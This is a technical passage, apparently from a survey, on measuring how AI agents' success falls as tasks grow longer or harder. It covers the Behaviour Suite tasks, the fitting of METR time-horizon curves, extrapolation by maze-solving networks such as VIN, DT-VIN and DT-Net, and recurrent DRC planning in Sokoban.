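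Gradual forgetting would produce a slower decline. If an agent lost the cue with a probability of 1 per cent per step and then guessed, it would be right 87 per cent of the time at length 30 and still 68 per cent of the time at length 100. The drop came instead from the training method, which adjusts a recurrent network by tracing each error back through earlier steps, in this case 30. At greater lengths, the network received no signal connecting the cue with the reward. Osband and colleagues could explain the drop because they already knew about this 30-step window. A tester who only suspects such a limit can check by changing it and seeing whether the drop moves. A window of 60 steps, for example, ought to move the drop to a length of about 60. In maze-solving networks, the number of layers can set a similar limit.

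#### The deep-sea task

The Behaviour Suite's deep-sea task tests exploration on a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, for even values of $N$ from 10 to 50. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell but stays the same between attempts. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and moving left carries none. An agent that goes right every time earns an extra reward of 1, for a total of 0.99.

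The small penalties therefore lead the agent away from the only worthwhile reward. An agent that acts at random finds that reward with probability $2^{-N}$ per attempt, which is about one in a thousand at $N = 10$ and one in a million at $N = 20$. In 10,000 attempts, it would find the reward about ten times on the smaller grid and would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it at all on the larger one. A plot of success after 10,000 attempts would show a steep drop between the two sizes, caused by the training budget. With 10 million attempts, the drop would occur on grids about ten columns wider.

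To avoid depending on one budget, Osband and colleagues also plotted how many attempts each agent needed to learn the task, with $2^N$ as a reference line. Only Bootstrapped DQN scaled well to large grids. It picks one of its several estimates and follows it for a whole attempt, so it can try an untested course of action for 50 steps instead of switching at every step. Its learning times rose so regularly that the researchers expected it to work on grids larger than 50 too.

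A follow-up paper, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020), compares three ways of exploring on the same task. Thompson sampling draws a policy at random, according to how likely each policy is to be the best given the data so far, and follows it for the whole attempt. K-learning adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Soft Q-learning favours actions with high estimated rewards but ignores how uncertain those estimates are. Only Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled to large grids. This was true whether the agents stored their estimates in a table or in a neural network, so the exploration method probably caused the difference.

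In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) trained small agents to split up problems, such as adding a long list of numbers, for a simulated language model. Their plots also mark a known limit with a line at the greatest complexity seen in training. The agents solved 94 per cent of problems within that range and 75 per cent over all complexities tested. The second figure includes the easier range, so the agents must have solved less than 75 per cent of problems beyond the line.

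### Reducing a curve to one number

To compare many agents, testers usually summarise each curve. A common method fits a logistic curve to the success rate on a logarithmic scale of length:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% point), and $\beta$ is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls around that point. The length at which the agent succeeds with some other probability $q$ is

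$$h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The 50% point is popular because it is the easiest to estimate. Near 0% or 100%, nearly all attempts have the same result, and a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot. Another option is the area under the curve, which gives an average success rate when divided by the range of task lengths.

We can't rank two agents with a single number if their curves cross. For example, suppose agent A has a 50% point of 100 steps and a slope of 1, while agent B has a 50% point of 60 steps and a slope of 3.

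| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% point | 100 steps | 60 steps |
| 80% point | 25 steps | 38 steps |
| Average success, up to 40 steps | 84% | 94% |
| Average success, up to 200 steps | 55% | 35% |

The curves cross at about 46 steps. B is more reliable on shorter levels and A on longer ones, so which agent ranks higher depends on the summary used. B is the better choice for someone who needs dependable performance on short levels, even though its 50% point is lower.

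*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports, for example, that in METR's results from August 2025, Grok 4 reached 50 per cent success on tasks of 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80 per cent success, however, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had the best figure before GPT-5, at 20 minutes.

Such crossings may be partly noise. METR (2026) compared several ways of fitting its data by how well each predicted models' results on held-out groups of tasks. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, and logistic curves with equal slopes never cross. When there are few tasks, a crossing is weak evidence of a real difference in slope unless it reappears when the tasks are resampled.

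### Human time as the measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon is the 50% point of a logistic curve fitted to tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to do it. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and averages their successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest.

METR's time horizon resembles a difficulty sweep, but it has no task generator and no optimal reward. Agents either pass or fail each task, so one that passes after wasting half its actions gets the same credit as one that works efficiently. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

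A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for a model isn't reflected in how long the task takes people.

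The horizon has grown quickly. In March 2026, METR put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. METR's test suite now includes much longer tasks.

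Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Obstacle density in a grid world has the same problem, because a change of a few percentage points matters far more near the threshold where open cells stop connecting.

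The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

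### When extending a fitted curve is unsafe

Two curves that nearly match over the measured range can differ greatly outside it. The table compares exponential decay with a logistic curve of slope 1, both passing through 50 per cent at the same task length.

| Length relative to the 50% point | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 91% |
| Half | 71% | 67% |
| Double | 25% | 33% |
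| Ten times | 0.1% | 9% |

A tester would need many attempts to tell the curves apart on the short levels. But at ten times the 50% point, the logistic curve predicts about 90 times as many successes as the other curve.

Results at the easy end can also distort the fit at the hard end. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few that occurred had made the fitted curve shallower, and so slower to fall to 50%. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

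In a difficulty sweep, occasional failures on trivial levels might come from badly formatted answers or crashed runs. A tester can allow for these failures by fitting a curve that levels off slightly below 100 per cent. One of METR's alternative fits does this by multiplying the predicted success rate by 0.995.

The estimate is least reliable when an agent succeeds on nearly everything. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

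A perfect score on short levels is an even weaker guide to performance on long ones. An agent that solves all of 100 ten-step levels could still have a true success rate as low as about 97 per cent at that length. If errors are fatal and equally likely at every step, its success rate at 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent. If the agent has a limit like the recurrent network's 30-step window, tests at 10 and 20 steps will not reveal it.

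Extending the trend from one model to the next carries a separate risk, because the rate of progress can change. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon of any model would be 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR's November update estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, with more than a month of the year left.

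## Maze-solving networks tested on larger and different mazes

Each layer of a convolutional network passes information a short distance across a map, so the number of layers should limit the length of the routes the network can find, much as the 30-step training window limited the recurrent network in the memory task. Researchers have tested this on networks built around value iteration, the algorithm that computes the optimal reward by spreading information about the goal outwards one step per update.

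### How a value iteration network works

A value iteration network (VIN) has the form of the value iteration update built into its layers, but learns the numbers that go into it. Convolutional layers first turn a picture of the map into a reward map with one number per cell. *Value Iteration Networks* shows a trained network whose learned rewards are strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere.

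The planning layers then repeat one update $K$ times. For a cell $x$,

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \max_a \sum_{d} \left[ W^R_a(d)\,R(x+d) + W^V_a(d)\,V_k(x+d) \right],$$

where $R$ is the reward map, $V_k$ is the current estimate of each cell's value, and $d$ runs over the nine positions in the 3 by 3 block centred on $x$. The weights $W$ are learned, and the network uses the same ones at every cell and in every repetition. For each action $a$ the update forms a weighted sum over the block, and then it keeps the highest. After the last repetition, a final layer reads the action scores at the agent's cell and turns them into a choice of move.

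The researchers trained VINs to imitate shortest paths on maps with random obstacles. They trained a new network for each map size and chose $K$ in proportion to the size, so information could flow from the goal to every cell. The VINs' success rate fell from 99.6 per cent on 8 by 8 maps to 97 per cent on 28 by 28 maps, while an ordinary convolutional network's fell from 97.9 to 74.2 per cent. Reusing the same weights for each repetition improved success. On 16 by 16 maps, the standard VIN succeeded in 99.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 95.6 per cent for a version with separate weights for each repetition. With a fifth of the training data, the gap widened, with the standard VIN at 98.2 per cent and the other version at 91.9 per cent.

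### How far information travels per layer

With a 3 by 3 block, each update uses information only from neighbouring cells. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Gated Path Planning Networks* that the result after $K$ updates depends on a square of the map $3+2K$ cells wide. With 20 updates that is 43 cells, far wider than a 15 by 15 maze. But value iteration has to pass the goal's value along the open cells of a route, so a winding route of 60 steps needs about 60 updates, even if the goal is just behind a wall.

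Lee and colleagues varied the number of updates and the width of the block. They also built the gated path planning network (GPPN), which replaces the maximum in the VIN update with a standard recurrent unit whose gates control how much of its memory it overwrites. The table gives the optimality rate on 15 by 15 mazes with moves in four directions.

| Updates | VIN, 3 by 3 block | VIN, 11 by 11 block | GPPN, 3 by 3 block | GPPN, 11 by 11 block |
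|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 79.0% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 85.5% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 30 | 71.2% | 86.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

An 11 by 11 block moves information five cells per update instead of one. This makes a large difference with five updates but very little with 20 or 30 in the GPPN, as we would expect if distance limited the small networks. Distance does not explain why the VIN drops from 93.4 to 71.2 per cent with ten more updates, because extra updates can only extend its reach.

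This is probably because deep networks are hard to train. Training passes an error signal back through the layers, and over many layers the signal can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Highway Value Iteration Networks* with shortcuts that let the signal skip layers. Their Highway VIN also tries random actions in some layers during training, and a filter discards the results that are worse than the ordinary update. The table gives success rates on 25 by 25 mazes, grouped by optimal path length.

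| Network | Layers | 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN | 300 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

Adding layers helps only if the network can still be trained at that depth. The 300-layer VIN has more than enough layers for every route in the table, but it solves almost none of them, even the shortest.

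One layer per step is also only a rule of thumb, since the 30-layer VIN solved half the levels with optimal paths of 60 to 130 steps. This is partly because the agent in this experiment turns on the spot, and each turn counts as a step even though the agent stays in place. An agent can also make correct moves before any information from the goal reaches it, such as leaving a dead end when that is the only sensible move.

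### 5,000 layers

Wang, Wu and colleagues built a much deeper network, DT-VIN ("dynamic transition" VIN). A VIN uses the same weights at every cell, so next to a wall it calculates as though the agent could walk through, and the reward map has to correct for this. DT-VIN computes separate weights for each cell from the part of the map around it, which takes 324 learned parameters instead of 36.

The researchers also changed the training so that, for a maze whose optimal path has 40 steps, they scored the outputs of layer 40, every tenth layer after it, and the last layer. Scoring the earlier layers gives the error signal a shorter way back through the network. No layer has to produce a route with more steps than there are layers up to that point, so the training method assumes the rule of one layer per step.

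Four networks were tested on mazes of 15, 25, 35 and 100 cells a side, using up to 5,000 layers on the largest. The table gives each network's success rate at its best depth on the two largest sizes.

| Maze | Optimal path length | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 by 35 | 1–100 | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35 by 35 | 100–200 | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 100.0% |
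| 35 by 35 | 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 by 100 | 1–600 | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 100.0% |
| 100 by 100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100 by 100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The researchers trained every network from scratch at each size, on 25,000 mazes of that size, so the table doesn't measure extrapolation to larger mazes. A zero means that a network trained on 100 by 100 mazes couldn't handle long routes in mazes of the same size.

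The best evidence that depth limits route length comes from DT-VIN, where the researchers could change only the depth. On 35 by 35 mazes, 300 layers did much better than 100 on routes of about 200 steps, and 600 layers did much better than 300 on routes of about 300 steps. But depth can't explain all the failures. The 5,000-layer network had nearly three layers for every step of an 1,800-step route and still failed on 11 per cent of the longest routes. Long routes were also rare in training, because using every reachable cell as a start favours short ones.

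#### Success without optimality

Highway VIN's optimality rate fell clearly below its success rate, while DT-VIN's two rates stayed close together. If a network always makes the same move in the same cell, such a gap can come only from mazes with loops. The agent either reaches the goal without entering any cell twice or goes round in circles forever. In a maze without loops, only the shortest route never repeats a cell, so every success is optimal. Wang, Wu and colleagues followed the procedure of Lee and colleagues, which carves a maze without loops and then deletes walls with a probability drawn at random for each maze. The resulting mazes range from almost no loops to nearly open floor.

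Their step limit of one step per map cell therefore also never cuts off an attempt that would have succeeded. The gap would probably be smaller on mazes with fewer loops, even with the same networks.

#### One network, two results

The two papers report different results for the plain VIN on small mazes. On 15 by 15 mazes, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that its success fell to 0 per cent once the optimal path exceeded 30 steps. Wang, Li and colleagues measured 96 per cent success on mazes of the same size with optimal paths of 30 to 60 steps. The most visible difference is that the agent steps in any of four directions in the first experiment, and goes forward or turns in the second. Lee and colleagues had already noticed that VINs do unusually well with turning moves, but could not find out why. Whatever the cause, the path length at which a network breaks down depends on both the network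 and the task.

### Training on small mazes and running for longer

Another approach is to train a network only on small mazes and then give it more computation on large ones. The network contains a recurrent block, a few layers whose output has the same shape as their input, so researchers can apply the block 20 times in training and 2,000 times in a test without adding weights. The network outputs an image that marks each pixel as on or off the shortest path, rather than a series of moves. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right, so the score is closer to an optimality rate than to a success rate.

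*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 and tested them on mazes of 13 by 13. With the 20 iterations used in training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes. Five more iterations raised this to over 70 per cent. A feed-forward network can't be run for extra iterations in this way, because each of its layers has different weights.

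In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the same group trained separate networks on mazes of 9, 11 and 13 cells a side and tested each at its own size. Recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal depth did almost equally well, and both did worse as the mazes got larger. Reusing weights, as recurrent networks do, helped when the test mazes were larger than the training mazes. With 44 layers each, recurrent networks solved 29.7 per cent of the 13 by 13 mazes and feed-forward networks solved 22.5 per cent.

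These early networks had a fault called overthinking, in which further iterations turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent it:

- They fed the original maze into the block at every iteration, so that errors in the network's internal state could not erase the problem.
- In part of the training, they ran the block for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution after another random number. This kept it from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration.

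The researchers again trained the networks on 9 by 9 mazes. On 59 by 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent without the random restarts. Without the repeated input, every network failed. On 201 by 201 mazes, the success rate was 74 per cent. In one example, a network solved an 801 by 801 maze in 20,000 iterations.

The fall from 97 to 74 per cent is about what a constant error rate per pixel would produce, so it need not mean that the network was nearing a limit. A 201 by 201 maze has 10.8 times as many pixels as a 59 by 59 one, so a constant rate would give $0.97^{10.8}$, or 72 per cent. Of the 26 mazes that the network got wrong, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven.

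### Same size, different maze

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, by Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, tested two published networks on more than size. DT-Net is the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues (the letters stand for "deep thinking", and it has nothing to do with DT-VIN). PI-Net is an implicit network, which Anil and colleagues built in 2022. An implicit network has no set number of iterations. Its answer comes from an internal state $u^*$ that another application of the block would leave unchanged,

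$$u^* = T(u^*, x),$$

where $x$ is the maze and $T$ is the block, and a numerical solver searches for that state. Both networks have about 780,000 weights, and both learned from the same 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9.

When only maze size changed, DT-Net with 3,000 iterations solved all 100 test mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but got worse above 59 by 59. Its scores were identical after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so more computation would not have helped. How its scores changed with maze size also depended partly on a memory setting in its solver. With this set to 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000 for their tests.

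Besides being the same size, the training mazes all had no loops and started at a dead end, a position with a single exit. Knutson and colleagues changed these two features one at a time.

When the start could have several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, while PI-Net's fell only to 0.94. The start was now a random cell, so some mazes still began at a dead end. If DT-Net solved those as reliably as before, its accuracy on the others was below 0.72. DT-Net's accuracy fell further with each additional exit, and the mistakes were often in or next to the start cell.

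The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew. Testing across maze sizes with these starts would therefore give a nearly flat curve well below 1, while testing with dead-end starts gives a flat curve at 1. Neither curve's shape reveals the problem, so a tester has to run both tests.

Loops reduced accuracy more than maze size did. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as soon as the mazes contained any loops, and PI-Net's dropped in nearly the same way. Extra iterations had made it possible to solve mazes with over a hundred times as many cells, but on 9 by 9 mazes with loops, iterations beyond 30 made no difference.

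### Dead-end filling

The failures on loops suggest what DT-Net does. Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze on paper:

1. Find every open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal.
2. Fill it in, as if it were a wall.
3. Repeat until no such cell is left.

In a maze without loops, the cells left unfilled are exactly the path from start to goal. Every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills it and the loop stays in the answer. DT-Net's wrong answers also contain loops.

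Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two outputs matched in 98.8 per cent of cases. On mazes with loops, the two made the same mistakes. This is stronger evidence that they work the same way than matches on mazes that both solve, where any correct method gives the same answer.

Dead-end filling works however many exits the start has. It would solve all the loop-free mazes on which DT-Net scored 0.72, so DT-Net has learned something that only resembles it. For example, DT-Net may mark every open neighbour of the start as part of the path. That rule is always right on the training mazes, where the start has only one open neighbour, but wrong when the start has several. This is a guess, though it would fit the mistakes around the start cell. PI-Net's answers also looked much like those of dead-end filling, but with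 short stretches missing, so exact matches were rare.

If a network does fill dead ends, the optimal path length is the wrong measure of difficulty. All the dead ends shrink at the same time, one cell per round, so the number of rounds depends on the longest dead-end branch. A maze with a short route and a long dead end therefore needs many rounds, even though a 1,000-cell corridor with no side branches needs none.

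Size can mislead as well. A carved maze with $m$ rooms a side has $(m-1)^2$ closed walls between neighbouring rooms, and opening any one of them creates a loop. If each opens with probability $p$, a perfect dead-end filler solves a share

$$(1-p)^{(m-1)^2}$$

of the mazes, namely those in which no wall opened. With $p = 0.01$, this gives:

| Maze | Rooms a side | Mazes solved by dead-end filling |
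|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 5 | 85% |
| 19 by 19 | 10 | 44% |
| 29 by 29 | 15 | 14% |
| 99 by 99 | 50 | Almost none |

The method solves loop-free mazes of any size, but with $p$ fixed at 0.01, larger mazes are more likely to contain a loop. A tester who raised only the size would therefore see a steep decline and might wrongly conclude that the method can't handle large mazes.

### What retraining mended

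The obvious remedy is to train on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues trained DT-Net again from scratch, along with a simpler implicit network called IT-Net and a 30-layer feed-forward network. They kept the training mazes at 9 by 9 and varied the probability of opening walls.

Raising the probability from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall test accuracy, most of all for DT-Net. By the formula above, only about 15 per cent of the training mazes would then have contained a loop. The researchers suspect that DT-Net switched to a different kind of method that can handle loops, but they could not identify it.

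The networks trained on mazes with loops did better overall but extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their accuracy dropped as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in size or number of loops. The DT-Net trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. So the network with the narrowest training kept its accuracy best as mazes grew, probably because dead-end filling is simple and works at every size, while a method that handles loops is more complex. Retraining on loops also doesn't address starts with several exits, which are a separate gap in the data.

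### Newer networks

Results for networks from 2025 and 2026 also depend on how long the networks run and what they trained on. The recurrent network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) outputs a list of moves instead of a picture. It trained on 39 by 39 mazes, with routes cut off at 100 steps. For longer routes, the researchers applied the network repeatedly. It was almost perfect on 39 by 39 mazes whatever the route length, but its performance tapered off on 99 by 99 mazes, which the paper attributes to the greater distance between start and goal.

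*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) retrained that design as a baseline, and the retrained network found a completely correct route in only 37.4 per cent of 39 by 39 mazes. This is so far from "almost perfect" that the training or scoring must have differed substantially. The paper's own network solved 61.6 per cent on average and 90.7 per cent in its best training run, so chance differences between training runs mattered about as much as the new design. The paper's network got 96.3 per cent of individual moves right. If its errors were independent, it would complete only about 2 per cent of 100-step routes, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the mazes.

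Several groups have built looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) lists scores on the Maze-Hard benchmark for one such family, Attractor Models, of 46.7 per cent with 7 million weights and 93.1 per cent with 27 million. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studied looped transformers on reasoning tasks other than mazes. More iterations at test time let them solve harder problems, but too many made the results worse, and the extra iterations helped only if training had also used enough of them.

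Overthinking still occurs in mazes too. Knutson and colleagues had found that on most mazes DT-Net's internal state never settles and ends up alternating between two states, both of which give the right answer. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, however, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) show a recent transformer-based network that cycles through a loop of internal states while its answer to one maze alternates between right and wrong. Whether that maze counts as solved depends on when the tester stops the network. Inui and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over many iterations instead of taking the last one. In many settings this made the answers steadier and more accurate, including on mazes unlike those in training.

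A maze network may also need to keep updating a pixel's internal state after its answer there is correct. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a published recurrent network that never loses a maze once it has solved it. They froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its answer became correct, while the rest of the network kept running. The network then solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved all 32 when they froze each pixel four iterations later. The rest of the maze evidently depends on those later updates, so a tester who stops the computation early to save time can cause failures.

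Outside this family, *Reasoning via Video* (2025) trained a video-generating model on easy mazes, and the trained model also outperformed the untrained one on medium and hard mazes. This is a much weaker result than DT-Net's perfect scores on larger mazes.

### What the curves say about architecture

These curves allow a fair comparison of designs in only a few cases. DT-Net and PI-Net have the same number of weights and the same training mazes, so the difference in their results at 99 by 99 must come from how they were trained and how they compute their answers. Lee and colleagues also tried to make VIN and GPPN comparable. They gave the GPPN an internal width of 150 and the VIN 600, because a GPPN has about four times as many weights at the same width.

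Most comparisons are between networks that differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in performance. DT-VIN, for example, differs from VIN in its separate weights for each cell, its training signal and its usable depth. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed these features one at a time on 35 by 35 mazes, and performance fell each time. But when they restored VIN's shared weights, they kept the new training signal, which they say harms a network with such simple weights. The test therefore probably overestimates how much the separate weights contribute.

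Graphics memory also limited the tests. At 300 layers, training a GPPN took 103 gigabytes, compared with 3 for a VIN and 15 for a Highway VIN. The researchers could therefore train the GPPN with at most 600 layers on 100 by 100 mazes, so we don't know how a deeper one would do on routes of 600 to 1,200 steps, where this one scored zero. The zeros for VIN and Highway VIN are stronger evidence of those networks' limits, because the researchers also tried 5,000 layers and found that 600 worked better.

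Training data may matter more than network design or training method. When Knutson and colleagues retrained DT-Net and IT-Net, which differ in both, the two generalised about equally well, and how well they did so changed a great deal with the share of loops in the training mazes. The feed-forward network had 8.9 million weights, more than six times as many as IT-Net and over ten times as many as DT-Net, but it could not run for longer on a larger maze.

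A tester can isolate the effect of extra computation in a recurrent network by changing the number of iterations after training. DT-Net has the same weights, design and training data whether it runs for 30 iterations or 3,000. If the longer run solves 99 by 99 mazes that the shorter one fails, the extra computation must be the cause. Comparing a VIN trained with 30 layers to another trained with 300 doesn't isolate this effect, because training may have gone wrong in the deeper one.

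## Game and routing policies tested on more boxes, goals and agents

The networks in the last section had to find one route, however large the maze. Many tasks get harder because there are more objects or agents to handle, such as boxes to push, blocks to stack or robots on one floor. An extra box lengthens the plan and can block the other boxes, even if the board stays the same size. When performance falls as objects are added, the drop can therefore have several causes at once.

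### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single early push can make the level unsolvable, for example by moving a box into a corner that isn't a target.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM") to play it. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each cell, and convolutions update each cell from its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers, runs through them three times before every move, and keeps its memory from one move to the next. The network learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and no part of it performs an explicit search.

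The training levels are 10 by 10 boards with four boxes. The agent has 120 steps to finish a level. It gets 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box on a target, and loses a small amount for each step. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels. A large feed-forward network solved 96 per cent and a value iteration network 56 per cent.

Guez and colleagues also made two harder sets of levels. For the medium set, they generated new levels and kept those that a small DRC failed ten times in a row. For the hard set, they kept the medium levels that a stronger DRC failed ten times. Their best agents solved 99 per cent of the ordinary levels, 95 per cent of the medium ones and 80 per cent of the hard ones. Some of this decline comes from how the levels were selected, because similar networks had already failed those in the harder sets. A tree search guided by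 a small DRC solved 94 per cent of the hard levels, but it took 10 hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for the network.

### More boxes on the same board

To test extrapolation, Guez and colleagues kept the board at 10 by 10 and added boxes. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, lost 18.5 per cent. I2A, an older agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate moves, had lost 34 per cent in the same test.

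If each box independently had the same chance of going wrong, an agent that solves 99 per cent of four-box levels would solve $0.99^{7/4}$, or 98.3 per cent, of seven-box levels. That loss of 0.7 points is about a fifth of what DRC(3,3) lost. An agent that started at 95 per cent would lose less than 4 points, far less than DRC(1,1) lost. Both networks lost more than the extra boxes alone can explain, so they must have made more errors per box, probably because boxes on a crowded board get in each other's way more often.

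Raw reward could hide these losses, as it did in Zelda, because each extra box adds a point to the maximum.

### Waiting before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave trained recurrent networks up to ten extra steps of computation at the start of each level, during which the agent's actions had no effect. Success on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent, but a network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board did not improve.

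Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked at which levels benefit from waiting steps. Six waiting steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 points, and more than about 16 lowered it slightly. Of all medium levels, 6.9 per cent were solved only with the six steps, and 2.2 per cent were solved only without them. A* search showed that the levels needing more waiting generally had longer optimal solutions. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, its attempt without extra time had put the first box on a target about four steps too early, because it took an easy box first and blocked the rest.

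The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps. Most of this circling seems to give it extra thinking time, since it has no action for standing still. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

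This matters for any score based on the optimal reward. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game, each step subtracts 0.1, so six steps of circling subtract 0.6. A gain of 4.7 points in success adds about 0.5 from the finishing bonus and the last box alone, and more if we include the penalties a failed attempt collects until the step limit. Circling on every level would therefore bring only a small benefit, but it is worthwhile on levels where the plan is still poor. The agent appears to do this. The researchers trained a probe, a simple readout, to extract the planned box moves from the network's memory. On hard levels, the extracted plan scored 51 per cent for accuracy at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at similar moments without one.

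Per-action accuracy would count many of these steps as mistakes. An agent that circles more on harder levels would show falling accuracy even if circling was the reason it solved them. A tester can check whether the agent is using the extra moves as time to think by adding waiting steps without penalty at the start and seeing if the extra moves disappear.

### Larger boards

The original DRC can't play on larger boards because its output layer only accepts 10 by 10 cells. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a small readout that works at any size, and tested the modified DRC on puzzles from public collections.

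| Board | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 cells in both directions | 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 in one direction | 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 in both | 484 | 13% |

The agent failed more than half of the puzzles at familiar sizes (first row), so size alone doesn't explain its failures on the large ones. People designed many of these puzzles to be difficult, and the replacement readout agreed with the original layer on only about 78 per cent of moves on medium levels. The larger puzzles may also be harder in other ways, so the fall from 45 to 13 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of size.

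A cleaner test used a zigzag of corridors that can be made any size. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none from 16 by 16 upwards. Giving it more time to compute never helped, whereas the maze networks in the last section could often solve larger mazes with more iterations.

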